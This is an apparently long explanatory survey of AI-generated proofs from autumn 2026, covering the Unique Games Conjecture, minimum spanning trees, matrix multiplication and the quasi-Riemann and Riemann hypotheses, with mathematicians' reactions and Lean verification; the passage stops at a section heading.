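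A third result speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about $n\log n$ steps for $n$ data points, and nobody had beaten that since the 1960s. The new method takes about $n(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$. Even if both methods had the same overhead, the new one would be twice as fast only when $\log n$ itself had about three trillion digits. Aaronson expects no practical use for the algorithm but thinks people who understood the new ideas in the release could do a great deal with them.

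Roman Sauer, whose own method the model had used, made the most informative comment on novelty. His trick, borrowed from the study of long-run behavior in dynamical systems, replaces a geometric space with a layered object that is easier to measure. Sauer had applied it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. The model used the trick and both papers in its solutions to two problems that Sauer said in Proofs and Prompts "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had applied a known tool where its inventor had not, much as Gemini had done with Kirszbraun's theorem, but OpenAI's model also carried the idea through to complete solutions.

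The writing got much worse reviews. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working toward the Unique Games Conjecture, read the model's proof of it on the evening of the release. Her husband, Aaronson, published her messages about it. She found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She said that many citations were irrelevant and that the paper used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule this out. To find out what one central component was for, she asked Astra, which pieced together the answer from statements scattered across the paper. But she also thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from the paper.

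Other readers had similar trouble. Lee recounts in Information Age that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Wilton's first impression was that the manuscripts varied wildly in quality. These are quick reactions to a handful of papers. A proof that is hard to read may still be correct, but any errors are harder to find, especially in the results that have no Lean proof. OpenAI had already promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

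Lee also asked the public model GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the proof, because an older model's assessment of a long argument is unreliable, whether favorable or unfavorable. Moshkovitz's experience suggests that models are currently more useful for navigating these papers than for judging them.

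Some critics objected to the release itself. Wilton compared it to a tsunami and argued that open problems, a resource mathematicians built up over decades, give the field structure and long-term goals. Wilton also objected that OpenAI named no authors and sent nothing to journals. A new organization, the Association for Human Mathematics, condemned the release, saying mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson rejected that argument, since anyone may try to solve an open problem and nobody could enforce a ban. He still wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

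The two sides are closer on what should happen next. Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the center, and Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts that it must always be the end goal. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) said in November that he tells students mathematics is not a race to prove something first "by button pressing". In mid-October, researchers had barely begun to understand most of the 372 results. The quasi-Riemann theorem was an early exception, as experts had unpacked its proof by October 19. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled this out as a difference from other recent AI proofs.

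## Unique Games and minimum spanning trees: two routes to a result in computer science

OpenAI's October release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in theoretical computer science. Seven weeks later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for another famous problem, finding minimum spanning trees. In both cases, an OpenAI model supplied the main ideas with little human guidance. OpenAI published the proof much as the model had written it, whereas Khanna, Putterman and Song checked and rewrote the algorithm before asking anyone else to read it.

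### What the Unique Games Conjecture says

A unique game is a puzzle about labels. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal must each choose 0, 1 or 2 as a label. Bob's number has to be one more than Ann's, Cal's one more than Bob's, and Ann's one more than Cal's, with 0 counting as one more than 2. If Ann picks 0, Bob must pick 1 and Cal must pick 2, and the last rule holds too. If the last rule instead requires Ann and Cal to pick the same number, the three can satisfy at most two of the rules. The game is "unique" because in every rule, either person's label determines the other's.

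An algorithm can easily find labels that satisfy every rule, if such labels exist. It gives one person a label, follows the rules from person to person, and tries another label if it reaches a contradiction. This method fails when even a few rules have to be broken. If 1% of the rules have to be broken, a chain of 100 randomly chosen rules contains at least one of them about 63% of the time, and every label after that may be wrong.

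Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, conjectured in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem, even if it only has to do slightly better than guessing. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese account of the problem's history, gives an example. With 1,000 labels, random choices satisfy about 0.1% of the rules. Satisfying 1% would be ten times better than chance, but still a very modest goal when some choice of labels satisfies 99%.

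Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) give the exact statement in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some choice satisfies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules from games where no choice satisfies more than a share $\varepsilon$. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe this is impossible, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

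Unique games matter mostly because of what they imply about approximation. Max-Cut, the network-splitting problem that Lee studied with Gemini, is a unique game with two labels, one for each group, and every rule requires the two ends of a link to have different labels. An algorithm from 1995 guarantees about 87.86% of the best possible cut. Fei and colleagues note that researchers had proved it NP-hard to guarantee more than 16/17, or about 94.1%, but nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee 90%. If Khot's conjecture is true, 87.86% is the most an efficient algorithm can guarantee.

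The conjecture also implies that some very crude algorithms are as good as possible. The vertex cover problem is to find the smallest set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge in a graph. One method repeatedly picks an edge with neither end in the set and adds both ends. Every solution must include at least one of those two vertices, so the resulting set is at most twice the minimum size. If Khot's conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set at most 1.99 times the minimum size. Earlier proofs ruled out only guarantees below $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

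### The model's new code

Nobody seems to have asked OpenAI's model to prove the conjecture. The prompt was about the limits of semidefinite programming, the technique behind the 87.86% algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) found from the summary of the model's reasoning that the conjecture arose as a subgoal. Ying Xie, of Kennesaw State University, had used AI systems to read 38 of the 372 results and pick out the new ideas in each.

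The proof is a reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula. The reduction converts the formula into a unique game. If the formula has a solution, some choice of labels satisfies nearly all the rules of the game; otherwise, every choice breaks nearly all of them. An efficient way to tell these two kinds of game apart would therefore solve 3SAT efficiently too.

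To create this large gap, proofs of this kind encode each answer with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy that checking a few entries can expose a wrong answer. The traditional choice is the long code, which uses $2^R$ bits to represent one of $R$ labels, so with ten labels, each one takes 1,024 bits. The game then compares entries at slightly different positions. A valid codeword must have matching entries at almost every such pair of positions, and a table that isn't close to any codeword must fail most of the comparisons.

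Flipping one of 101 random bits changes their majority only about 8% of the time, but it always changes their parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). Parity is a linear function, the kind that earlier work on the conjecture could analyze, and majority is nonlinear.

The model's code, which Xie calls a "latent alphabet gadget", is far more elaborate than a majority vote but uses the same contrast. The output of its nonlinear decoder rarely changes when the positions shift slightly, so an honest codeword passes nearly every test. The same shifts disturb any sufficiently large family of linear functions at least one time in eight. Together, these properties let the model apply an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra unchanged.

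The code's basic block takes three numbers $x_1,x_2,x_3$ and forms the products $x_2x_3$, $x_1x_3$ and $x_1x_2$. The model builds larger codes by nesting these blocks recursively, and bounds how much each level weakens the test. In 2018, Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had proposed getting the same effect with higher-degree polynomials, but could not fit their tests into a complete proof. The model kept the degree at two and changed the shifts instead.

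The proof has unusually strong formal support. According to Xie, the Lean version has 475 files and proves the full conjecture. It also proves from scratch three major earlier theorems that a human author would have cited, including the one by Khot, Minzer and Safra. The argument uses no other manuscript from the release, so it avoids the chain of dependencies behind the model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem.

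The main remaining risk is a mistake in the formal statement. A Lean version of the conjecture has to define efficient computation and NP-hardness, which leaves more room for error than the nine-line statement of the quasi-Riemann theorem. Xie did not compile the Lean files, and OpenAI's own catalogue listed their review status as "unchecked" in October.

### What readers made of the proof

This code is the component that Dana Moshkovitz had to ask Astra about. In the messages Aaronson published, she wrote that she had asked what the code guarantees when the answers are honest and when they are not. A well-written paper would normally state both guarantees together in a lemma.

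She did not recognize the new code as either the long code or the more compact "short code" that specialists also use, and called it "some alien craziness". She still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code, built from half-spaces. She also noticed that the release contains direct proofs of the best possible hardness results for Max-Cut and the other main applications. These proofs do not use the conjecture, so an error in the Unique Games proof would not necessarily affect them.

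Xie's notes help with a result related to the impossibility results that Moshkovitz had found missing from the manuscript. Sanjeev Arora, Barak and Steurer had developed an algorithm for unique games that is much faster than trying every possibility. If the model's reduction turned a 3SAT formula into a game that was only moderately larger, their algorithm would also solve 3SAT surprisingly fast.

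The model's reduction avoids this because its games are enormous. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, their size is a fixed power of the formula's length, but as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, that power grows like a tower of exponents. A tower of four 2s, $2^{2^{2^2}}$, is 65,536, and adding a fifth 2 gives a number with almost 20,000 digits. Xie points out that the manuscript never discusses this growth, though a specialist would want to know about it before trusting the result.

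Xie's notes explain the proof but don't verify it. They come from AI readings followed by a review of the theorem statements and selected arguments, and their claim that the code is new is based on a limited search of the literature. But they match Moshkovitz's first impression that a new recursive code is central to the argument.

Xie has also tested whether ideas from the release are useful elsewhere. Another of its computer science papers contains a lemma about circuits with three layers of logic gates. Xie combined the lemma with known methods to prove a lower bound on the size of circuits with any fixed number of layers, and plans to publish the proof separately. Reusing a lemma this way is a better sign of understanding than summarizing it.

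Other specialists were slower to build on the Unique Games proof itself. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) was one of the papers that still stated Unique Games as a conjecture in October. This is weak evidence of doubt about the proof, since its authors may have written most of the paper before OpenAI's release.

### The race to publish first

Rumors of the proof reached specialists almost a month before OpenAI released it. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), received a text message on September 11 asking whether he was about to settle the conjecture. He thought it was a joke until more messages arrived, suggesting that he immediately publish any results of his own.

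He and two MIT graduate students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had found a proof of a closely related statement in April and were still writing it up. The threat of an AI proof pushed them to publish early. On September 14 they posted a 95-page manuscript and noted on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not yet what they wanted. Huxiu reports that some sections were little more than definitions, theorems and proofs. Readers soon found the same fault, among others, in OpenAI's manuscript.

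The theorem by Fei and colleagues concerns 4-to-1 games, in which a label on one side of a rule determines the label on the other, but a label on the second side leaves four options on the first. Following the rules from person to person no longer works, because each step backward multiplies the options by four, and ten steps allow $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations. They proved that even if some choice of labels satisfies every rule, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies more than a tiny share.

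The words "every rule" matter because the Unique Games Conjecture has to allow for a few broken rules, since games whose rules can all be satisfied are easy to solve. This makes the conjecture unsuitable for some applications, including graph coloring. Fei and colleagues' theorem implies that coloring a three-colorable graph with any fixed number of colors, such as 100 or a million, is NP-hard. Researchers had previously proved this only for up to five colors.

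The best known efficient algorithms use slightly fewer than $n^{0.2}$ colors for a graph with $n$ vertices, which is about 16 for a million vertices and 100 for ten billion. The new theorem shows that, unless P = NP, the number of colors used by any efficient algorithm must grow with $n$.

The earlier proof for 2-to-1 games started from linear equations. An algorithm can quickly tell whether a system of them has an exact solution, so the problem is hard only when even the best solution violates some equations. The proof therefore always left a few rules broken. Fei and colleagues started from quadratic equations, for which finding an exact solution is NP-hard. Their code could handle only linear equations, so they treated each product $xy$ as a new variable and added a test that the new variables are products. This broke another part of the proof, and to repair it they needed a further construction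 and a recently discovered code. In a Quanta Magazine interview recounted by Huxiu, Fei compared the months of failure to having round and triangular puzzle pieces that would not fit together.

They posted a polished version on October 8, two days after OpenAI's release. It first describes two of their earlier attempts and why those failed, then presents the final construction, so a reader can see what each part is for. The three state that the mathematical ideas are their own and that they used ChatGPT only for polishing and proofreading.

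OpenAI's release also included the 2-to-1 version with every rule satisfied, which is stronger than the researchers' theorem. By hurrying, they were first by about three weeks to the 4-to-1 version and its consequences for coloring. This did not change what they had proved, but researchers who have spent years on a problem may reasonably care about being first.

### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network using the links available. Suppose four towns could be joined by roads with these costs: A–B 1, B–C 2, A–C 3, C–D 4 and B–D 5. The minimum spanning tree consists of A–B, B–C and C–D, for a total cost of 7. It cannot include new junctions between the towns, unlike the Steiner trees that Karthik studied with Gemini.

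This problem is easy to solve reasonably fast. An algorithm can sort the links from lowest to highest cost, then add each in turn unless it would close a loop. But sorting $m$ links takes about $m\log m$ steps, and computer scientists wanted to know whether a number of steps proportional to $m$ would be enough. No algorithm can do better, because it has to look at every link.

Bernard Chazelle came close in 2000 with an algorithm that takes about $m\,\alpha$ steps, where $\alpha$ is the inverse of the Ackermann function. The Ackermann function grows so fast that $\alpha$ is at most 4 for any network that could exist. Removing the factor of $\alpha$ would make no practical difference, but the question of whether it could be removed stayed open for decades and became a test of how well researchers understood the problem.

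In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran found an algorithm and proved it as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, without knowing its running time. Their proof covers algorithms that use the edge weights only by comparing them, as is standard for this problem. If the new algorithm also works this way, then theirs runs in linear time too.

In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan had already published an algorithm that makes random choices and runs in linear time on average. It relies on what *Linear-Time MST and Arborescences* (Salavatipour and Yu, 2025) calls heavy edges. A link is heavy relative to a partial network if adding it would close a loop in which it is the most expensive link. In the example, A–C is heavy once A–B and B–C are in place. The cheapest tree never needs a heavy link, because the rest of the loop already connects its two ends through cheaper links.

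In outline, the algorithm first shrinks the network by merging towns along links that must be in the answer. It then works as follows:

1. Keep each link with probability ½.
2. Find the cheapest network in this random sample, using the same method.
3. Discard every link in the original network that is heavy compared with it.
4. Solve the much smaller problem that remains.

With 1,000 towns and 100,000 links, at most about 2,000 links survive the third step on average. The answer is always correct, and chance affects only the running time. An algorithm without randomness needs another way to throw out nearly all the useless links quickly, even on a network designed to defeat it.

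Khanna, Putterman and Song's preprint, posted on November 23, 2026, gives a deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) that runs in linear time on every input. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra at two of its highest effort settings, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Khanna, Putterman and Song then carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it.

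So the experts did most of their work after the discovery. In Google's collection from February, specialists had typically steered the model during the search. Here the model needed little steering, and the experts acted more like referees and editors who then put their names to the result. The statement Aaronson quotes does not include the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell from the paper how often a model solves a problem of this difficulty.

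Other computer scientists who disclosed their use of AI that autumn divided the work with it differently. Another paper on spanning trees, *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), is about finding trees of nearly minimum total length when the data is divided among many machines. The researchers developed the underlying ideas in discussions with GPT-6 Astra and verified everything themselves.

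In *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques* (2026), by contrast, nearly all the ideas and proofs came from people. ChatGPT proved one theorem and pointed out a connection to earlier work. The authors found its proof hard to understand and substantially rewrote it. A model's writing can evidently be hard to follow even when specialists ask for a single theorem in their own field.

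### What a specialist reader received

The five questions from the beginning bring out the differences between the two results:

| | Unique Games Conjecture | Minimum spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | OpenAI chose a related problem, and the model took up the conjecture as a subgoal | Presumably the authors |
| Who steered? | Probably nobody, since most of the October results came from one prompt | The authors, but very little |
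| Who filtered? | OpenAI | The authors |
| Who checked? | Lean | The authors |
| Who understands it? | Specialists were still working it out in October | The authors |

The first two rows are more alike than the labels "bulk" and "expert-directed" suggest. In both, a model found the argument largely by itself, and the second argument came from a newer model. Comparing them therefore gives little information about whether experts help a model find proofs, but it does show what experts can add once a proof exists.

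Moshkovitz is a good example of the intended reader because, according to Aaronson, she had also spent about two years on minimum spanning trees. She had to reconstruct the Unique Games manuscript with a model's help and had no human author to question, whereas she could read a spanning-tree paper that three specialists had already simplified and ask them about any unclear step.

A Lean proof may have the advantage on correctness, though. If the theorem is stated properly, the proof is stronger evidence than a check by three authors, who can overlook the same gap that the model did. Guan and Yogev were experts too, but Google's model found a fatal flaw in their cryptography preprint. The ideal would be a formal proof together with a paper by people who understand it. The spanning tree paper would be easier to formalize now that its authors have simplified the argument.

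### More results in November

The spanning tree algorithm attracted less attention than it would have a year earlier because so many other problems were solved in the same month. On November 8, Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported that an AI system had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson had expected this result, and in 2019 he had blogged about a human attempt at a proof that turned out to be wrong.

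Yupan Liu's proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE is closer to the spanning tree paper, because an individual researcher used AI and published the result under his own name. In the problem he studied, a weak verifier with a quantum computer questions an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover. Liu showed that two messages are enough to settle every problem that a longer conversation can, namely those solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that this would have been one of the top complexity results of 2025, but by late November 2026 he had to remind himself that it had happened.

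Most of the other results came directly from companies. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The conjecture compares the determinant and the permanent, which for a two-by-two table with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$ are $ad-bc$ and $ad+bc$. The determinant of a large table is easy to compute, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent can't be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications.

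Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations for an $n$-by-$n$ table must be at least about

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}=n^{c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

for some constant $c>0$. The exponent on the right keeps growing with $n$, so the number eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both are far below the best known method, which takes about $2^n$ operations.

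Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs use similar techniques. Both proofs come with Lean versions. He credits the companies and names no mathematician who steered either proof, so it is hard to tell where the proofs fall between expert-directed and bulk work.

VP ≠ VNP is a simplified relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP rose from 95% to 96% after the proofs. It had been 97% before the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that 3SAT takes exponential time.

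On November 24 OpenAI proved that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^{9/4}$ steps. The method taught in school takes about $n^3$. Since Volker Strassen's discovery in the late 1960s, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and the October release lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. For $n=10{,}000$, the school method takes about a trillion steps, while a method with exponent 9/4 takes about a billion, before any overhead. The November paper shows that the exponent can't be lowered further.

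The October half is only 13 pages long and has a Lean version. Xie notes that it proves fast methods exist without producing one, and that it gives no matrix size at which they would be competitive. The November half surprised Aaronson more. Many of his colleagues were confident that the true exponent was 2, and he had expected proving anything higher to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

That evening, OpenAI also settled the exponent of $\log n$ in the number of operations needed for the Fourier transform. The October method had improved only negligibly on the standard one. The new result shows that the transform can be computed in $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $\log n$, and that no method of the same kind can do better.

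OpenAI's other releases on November 24 solved what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, which means maximizing a quantity, such as profit, within linear limits, such as limits on supplies. One problem was to find a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of variables and limits but not on how many digits the numbers have.

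The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, under which a short path of edges would connect any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof has been verified in Lean, a proof checker. The widely used simplex method finds the best solution by moving along such edges. If the shortest path can be very long, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the method fast on every problem, so the new algorithm has to do something other than follow edges.

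Aaronson now assumes that any proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, because the companies have repeatedly backed up their claims with Lean. That is a reasonable assumption about proofs, and he is probably right that critics make too much of unused code or small differences between a Lean proof and its prose version. A difference between the Lean theorem and the original problem would be more serious, and a good record makes people less likely to look for one. He also thinks it may take years to understand the solutions. He reports that by late November the companies had stopped issuing press releases and simply uploaded the papers.

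## The zeta function: a result from a bulk release and one from an expert's work

Two of the most important AI proofs of autumn 2026 concern the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The quasi-Riemann theorem, from OpenAI's October release, limits where the function can be zero. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found by working with Claude. Number theorists worked out the main ideas of OpenAI's proof within two weeks, but Alpöge released his before he fully understood it, even though he had directed the work.

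### Zeros and primes

For any number $s$ greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\text{ prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

At $s=2$ the sum is about 1.645. The product on the right runs over only the primes. It equals the sum because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. This product is why the function carries information about primes.

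In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which form a plane with the real part as the horizontal coordinate. Its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find and are called trivial. All the others lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. They are symmetric about the middle of the strip, so a zero with real part 0.9 would have a partner with real part 0.1. Riemann's hypothesis is that they all lie on the middle line, where the real part is ½.

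The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number $x$, roughly one number in $\ln x$ is prime, or about one in 14 near a million. Adding up these chances for the numbers below a million predicts 78,627 primes, and the actual count is 78,498. Each zero adds a wave to the difference between the predicted and true counts, and the wave from a zero with real part $\beta$ grows roughly like $x^\beta$. If every zero has real part ½, the error stays near $\sqrt x$, which is 1,000 when $x$ is a million. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the primes then deviate from the prediction no more than if each number were prime by independent chance.

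Mathematicians have known since 1896 that no zero has real part exactly 1, but they could not rule out zeros very close to that line. The region they had proved to be free of zeros gets narrower higher up the strip, so a zero with real part 0.999999 could still have existed far enough up. They had also proved limits on how many exceptions to the hypothesis there could be. Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* describes a 2024 improvement to those limits.

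OpenAI's theorem is that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no zero in the strip has a real part below 1/8, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues note that the error in estimating the number of primes below $x$ is then at most about $x^{7/8}$. There are about $1.8\times10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. Ignoring smaller factors, the new theorem limits the error there to about $10^{21}$, or about 5% of the count, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about $10^{12}$.

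The theorem also covers relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example in which the terms of the sum get weights according to their remainder on division by 4:

$$1-\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{5^s}-\frac1{7^s}+\cdots$$

The zeros of this function determine how evenly the odd primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of all these functions also have real part ½.

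### How the model's proof works

Wherever $\zeta$ is zero, $1/\zeta$ is infinite, so clearing a region of zeros means showing that $1/\zeta$ stays finite there. For $s>1$,

$$\frac{1}{\zeta(s)}=\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\mu(n)}{n^s}=1-\frac1{2^s}-\frac1{3^s}-\frac1{5^s}+\frac1{6^s}-\cdots$$

The Möbius function $\mu(n)$ is 0 if $n$ is divisible by a square greater than 1. Otherwise it is $+1$ if $n$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. The better these signs cancel, the larger the region where $1/\zeta$ remains finite. They cancel almost completely for $n$ up to a million, where the values add up to 212, but mathematicians could not prove that the cancellation stays strong as $n$ grows, because the signs follow no obvious pattern.

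The model's proof replaces the signs with Gauss sums, which have more structure. A Gauss sum adds up evenly spaced points on a circle, each multiplied by a weight from a repeating pattern. In a number system that contains the cube roots of 1, an old identity expresses $\mu$ in terms of cubic Gauss sums. These sums are also the coefficients of a cubic theta function, which has known symmetries. In a limited search, Xie found no earlier use of those symmetries to bound sums of $\mu$.

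In *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, Baiying Liu (2026) summarizes the argument as calculating the same average in two ways. The first uses the symmetry of the theta function to put an upper limit on the average. The second isolates a part that contains the reciprocal of an L-function. If that L-function had a zero too far to the right, this part would be larger than the limit allows.

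The second calculation also produces unwanted terms with sixth-power patterns, and the best general bounds for these are too weak. The theta function's symmetry converts them into terms with quadratic patterns, for which a sharper bound was available. Xie considers this conversion a central step to check.

The number 7/8 comes from a simple balance. The proof first establishes a boundary of 11/12. It then adds extra prime factors to the average, with a combined length $\ell$, and the boundary moves to

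$$B=\frac{11}{12}-\frac{\ell}{4}.$$

A larger $\ell$ gives a better theorem, but one of the error terms vanishes completely only for $\ell$ up to $1/6$. Taking $\ell=1/6$ gives $11/12-1/24=7/8$. The second stage needs the 11/12 theorem, which is the result of the first.

### Two weeks of unpacking

It is unclear how the model found this proof. OpenAI says only that the proof did not come from its standard procedure, which was one prompt to one agent for most of the October results. Besides the 199-page main paper, the release includes a second paper that reaches 11/12 by a different argument, and Xie notes that people edited it. Although the quasi-Riemann theorem came out with a bulk release, it is therefore poor evidence of what a one-prompt run can do.

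According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relies in part on techniques pioneered by two of the number theorists who worked through it, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", whereas mathematicians had long expected such a theorem to need new concepts. Leech and colleagues report that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

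Others soon modified the proof. On October 10, four days after the release, Liu published a detailed summary and a small improvement, raising $\ell$ from 0.16667 to 0.16684, which lowers the boundary from 0.875 to 0.874957. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered it a little further, and *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extended the method to other number systems.

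These papers are only moderate evidence of human understanding. Liu used OpenAI's Codex to help draft the paper and search for better bounds, and Claude to audit it, and a model can adjust parameters without anyone having grasped why the method works. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, is more convincing because it takes a different route, with the aim of a shorter and more readable proof. Ji works with the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$, and uses Gauss sums of a fourth-power kind. In this setting the main trick fits on one line. If $c$ is an odd Gaussian integer with no repeated prime factor and $g(c)$ is its Gauss sum, then

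$$\frac{g(c)^2}{|c|^2}=\mu(c)\times(\text{a number of absolute value }1).$$

The squared Gauss sum thus contains the sign that the proof needs. The argument is simpler, but its boundary of 599/600 is much weaker.

| Proof | Date in 2026 | No zeros with real part above |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second paper | October 6 | 11/12, or about 0.9167 |
| OpenAI, main paper | October 6 | 7/8, or 0.875 |
| Liu | October 10 | 0.874957 |
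| *Amplified moments* | October | 0.8748867 |
| Ji | November | 599/600, or about 0.9983 |
| Alpöge, with Claude | November 20 | 1/2 |

Other mathematicians were cautious about the release at first. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) listed reasons, including that most of the manuscripts were unreadable and that automatic translation into Lean can go wrong. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used the 7/8 theorem only as a stated assumption, and disclosed that its author had examined neither the proof nor the Lean version. The de Bruijn–Newman constant is 0 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the best bound without assuming the 7/8 theorem was 0.2. Stating the theorem as an assumption was a sensible way to use a new result that few people had read, although Alpöge's proof made the bound obsolete within weeks.

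The Lean proof is strong evidence for the theorem. The formal statement is short, and Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. According to Liu, the Lean proof covers the 7/8 boundary for the zeta function, the Dirichlet L-functions and one other family. It does not cover the applications later in the paper, so readers still have to rely on the written arguments for those.

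### Alpöge's work with Claude

By August 2026, Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude did make significant progress on a related problem. Anthropic says this progress was an unintended byproduct of the original request, and that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the result to see how it related to earlier work.

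Alpöge's attempt took a different direction. As a student he had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and had tried to learn any tools he might need. By his timeline, the successful line of work began on October 6, the day of OpenAI's release. He says he recognized one of OpenAI's lesser arguments, about a special kind of zero called a Siegel zero, as a weak form of a method that Sergei Stepanov had invented for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. So he seems to have got at least a hint from the bulk release.

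Mathematicians long ago proved the simpler analogue, which concerns equations over finite number systems. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions. The repeats, or multiplicity, make the bound strong, and mathematicians detect them by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, which is one reason nobody could transfer the method to the original problem.

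Alpöge found a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together, and steered Claude toward the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied the missing multiplicity by proposing a long chain of theta lifts, with each link acting as one more repeated zero. Theta lifts are operations that turn a function with one set of symmetries into a function with another. To handle a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt X$, or 1,000 links when $X$ is a million. Alpöge singled this out as the step that would astonish other mathematicians.

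Around this point he could also no longer follow the details, because the later parts depend on the theory of functions with very large groups of symmetries, which he says he has never mastered. He had seen a multiplicity of two and was confident that longer chains would produce higher multiplicities, but Claude did the technical work. "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled near that finish line," he wrote, as quoted in Quanta Magazine.

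Alpöge had the result on Monday, November 16, and released it that Friday. Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages of human-readable text, which Alpöge withheld because he considered it unreadable slop. He instead released about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note, in which he admitted to presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the code is probably longer than all the Lean humans have ever written.

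Alpöge's expertise evidently mattered, since he chose the method, found the simplified setting and recognized that the pieces might fit together. It is harder to say how much it mattered, because there is no record of what the same model does when given only the problem statement, and Alpöge has not published how many of his attempts failed or what the computing cost.

### Checking 17 million lines

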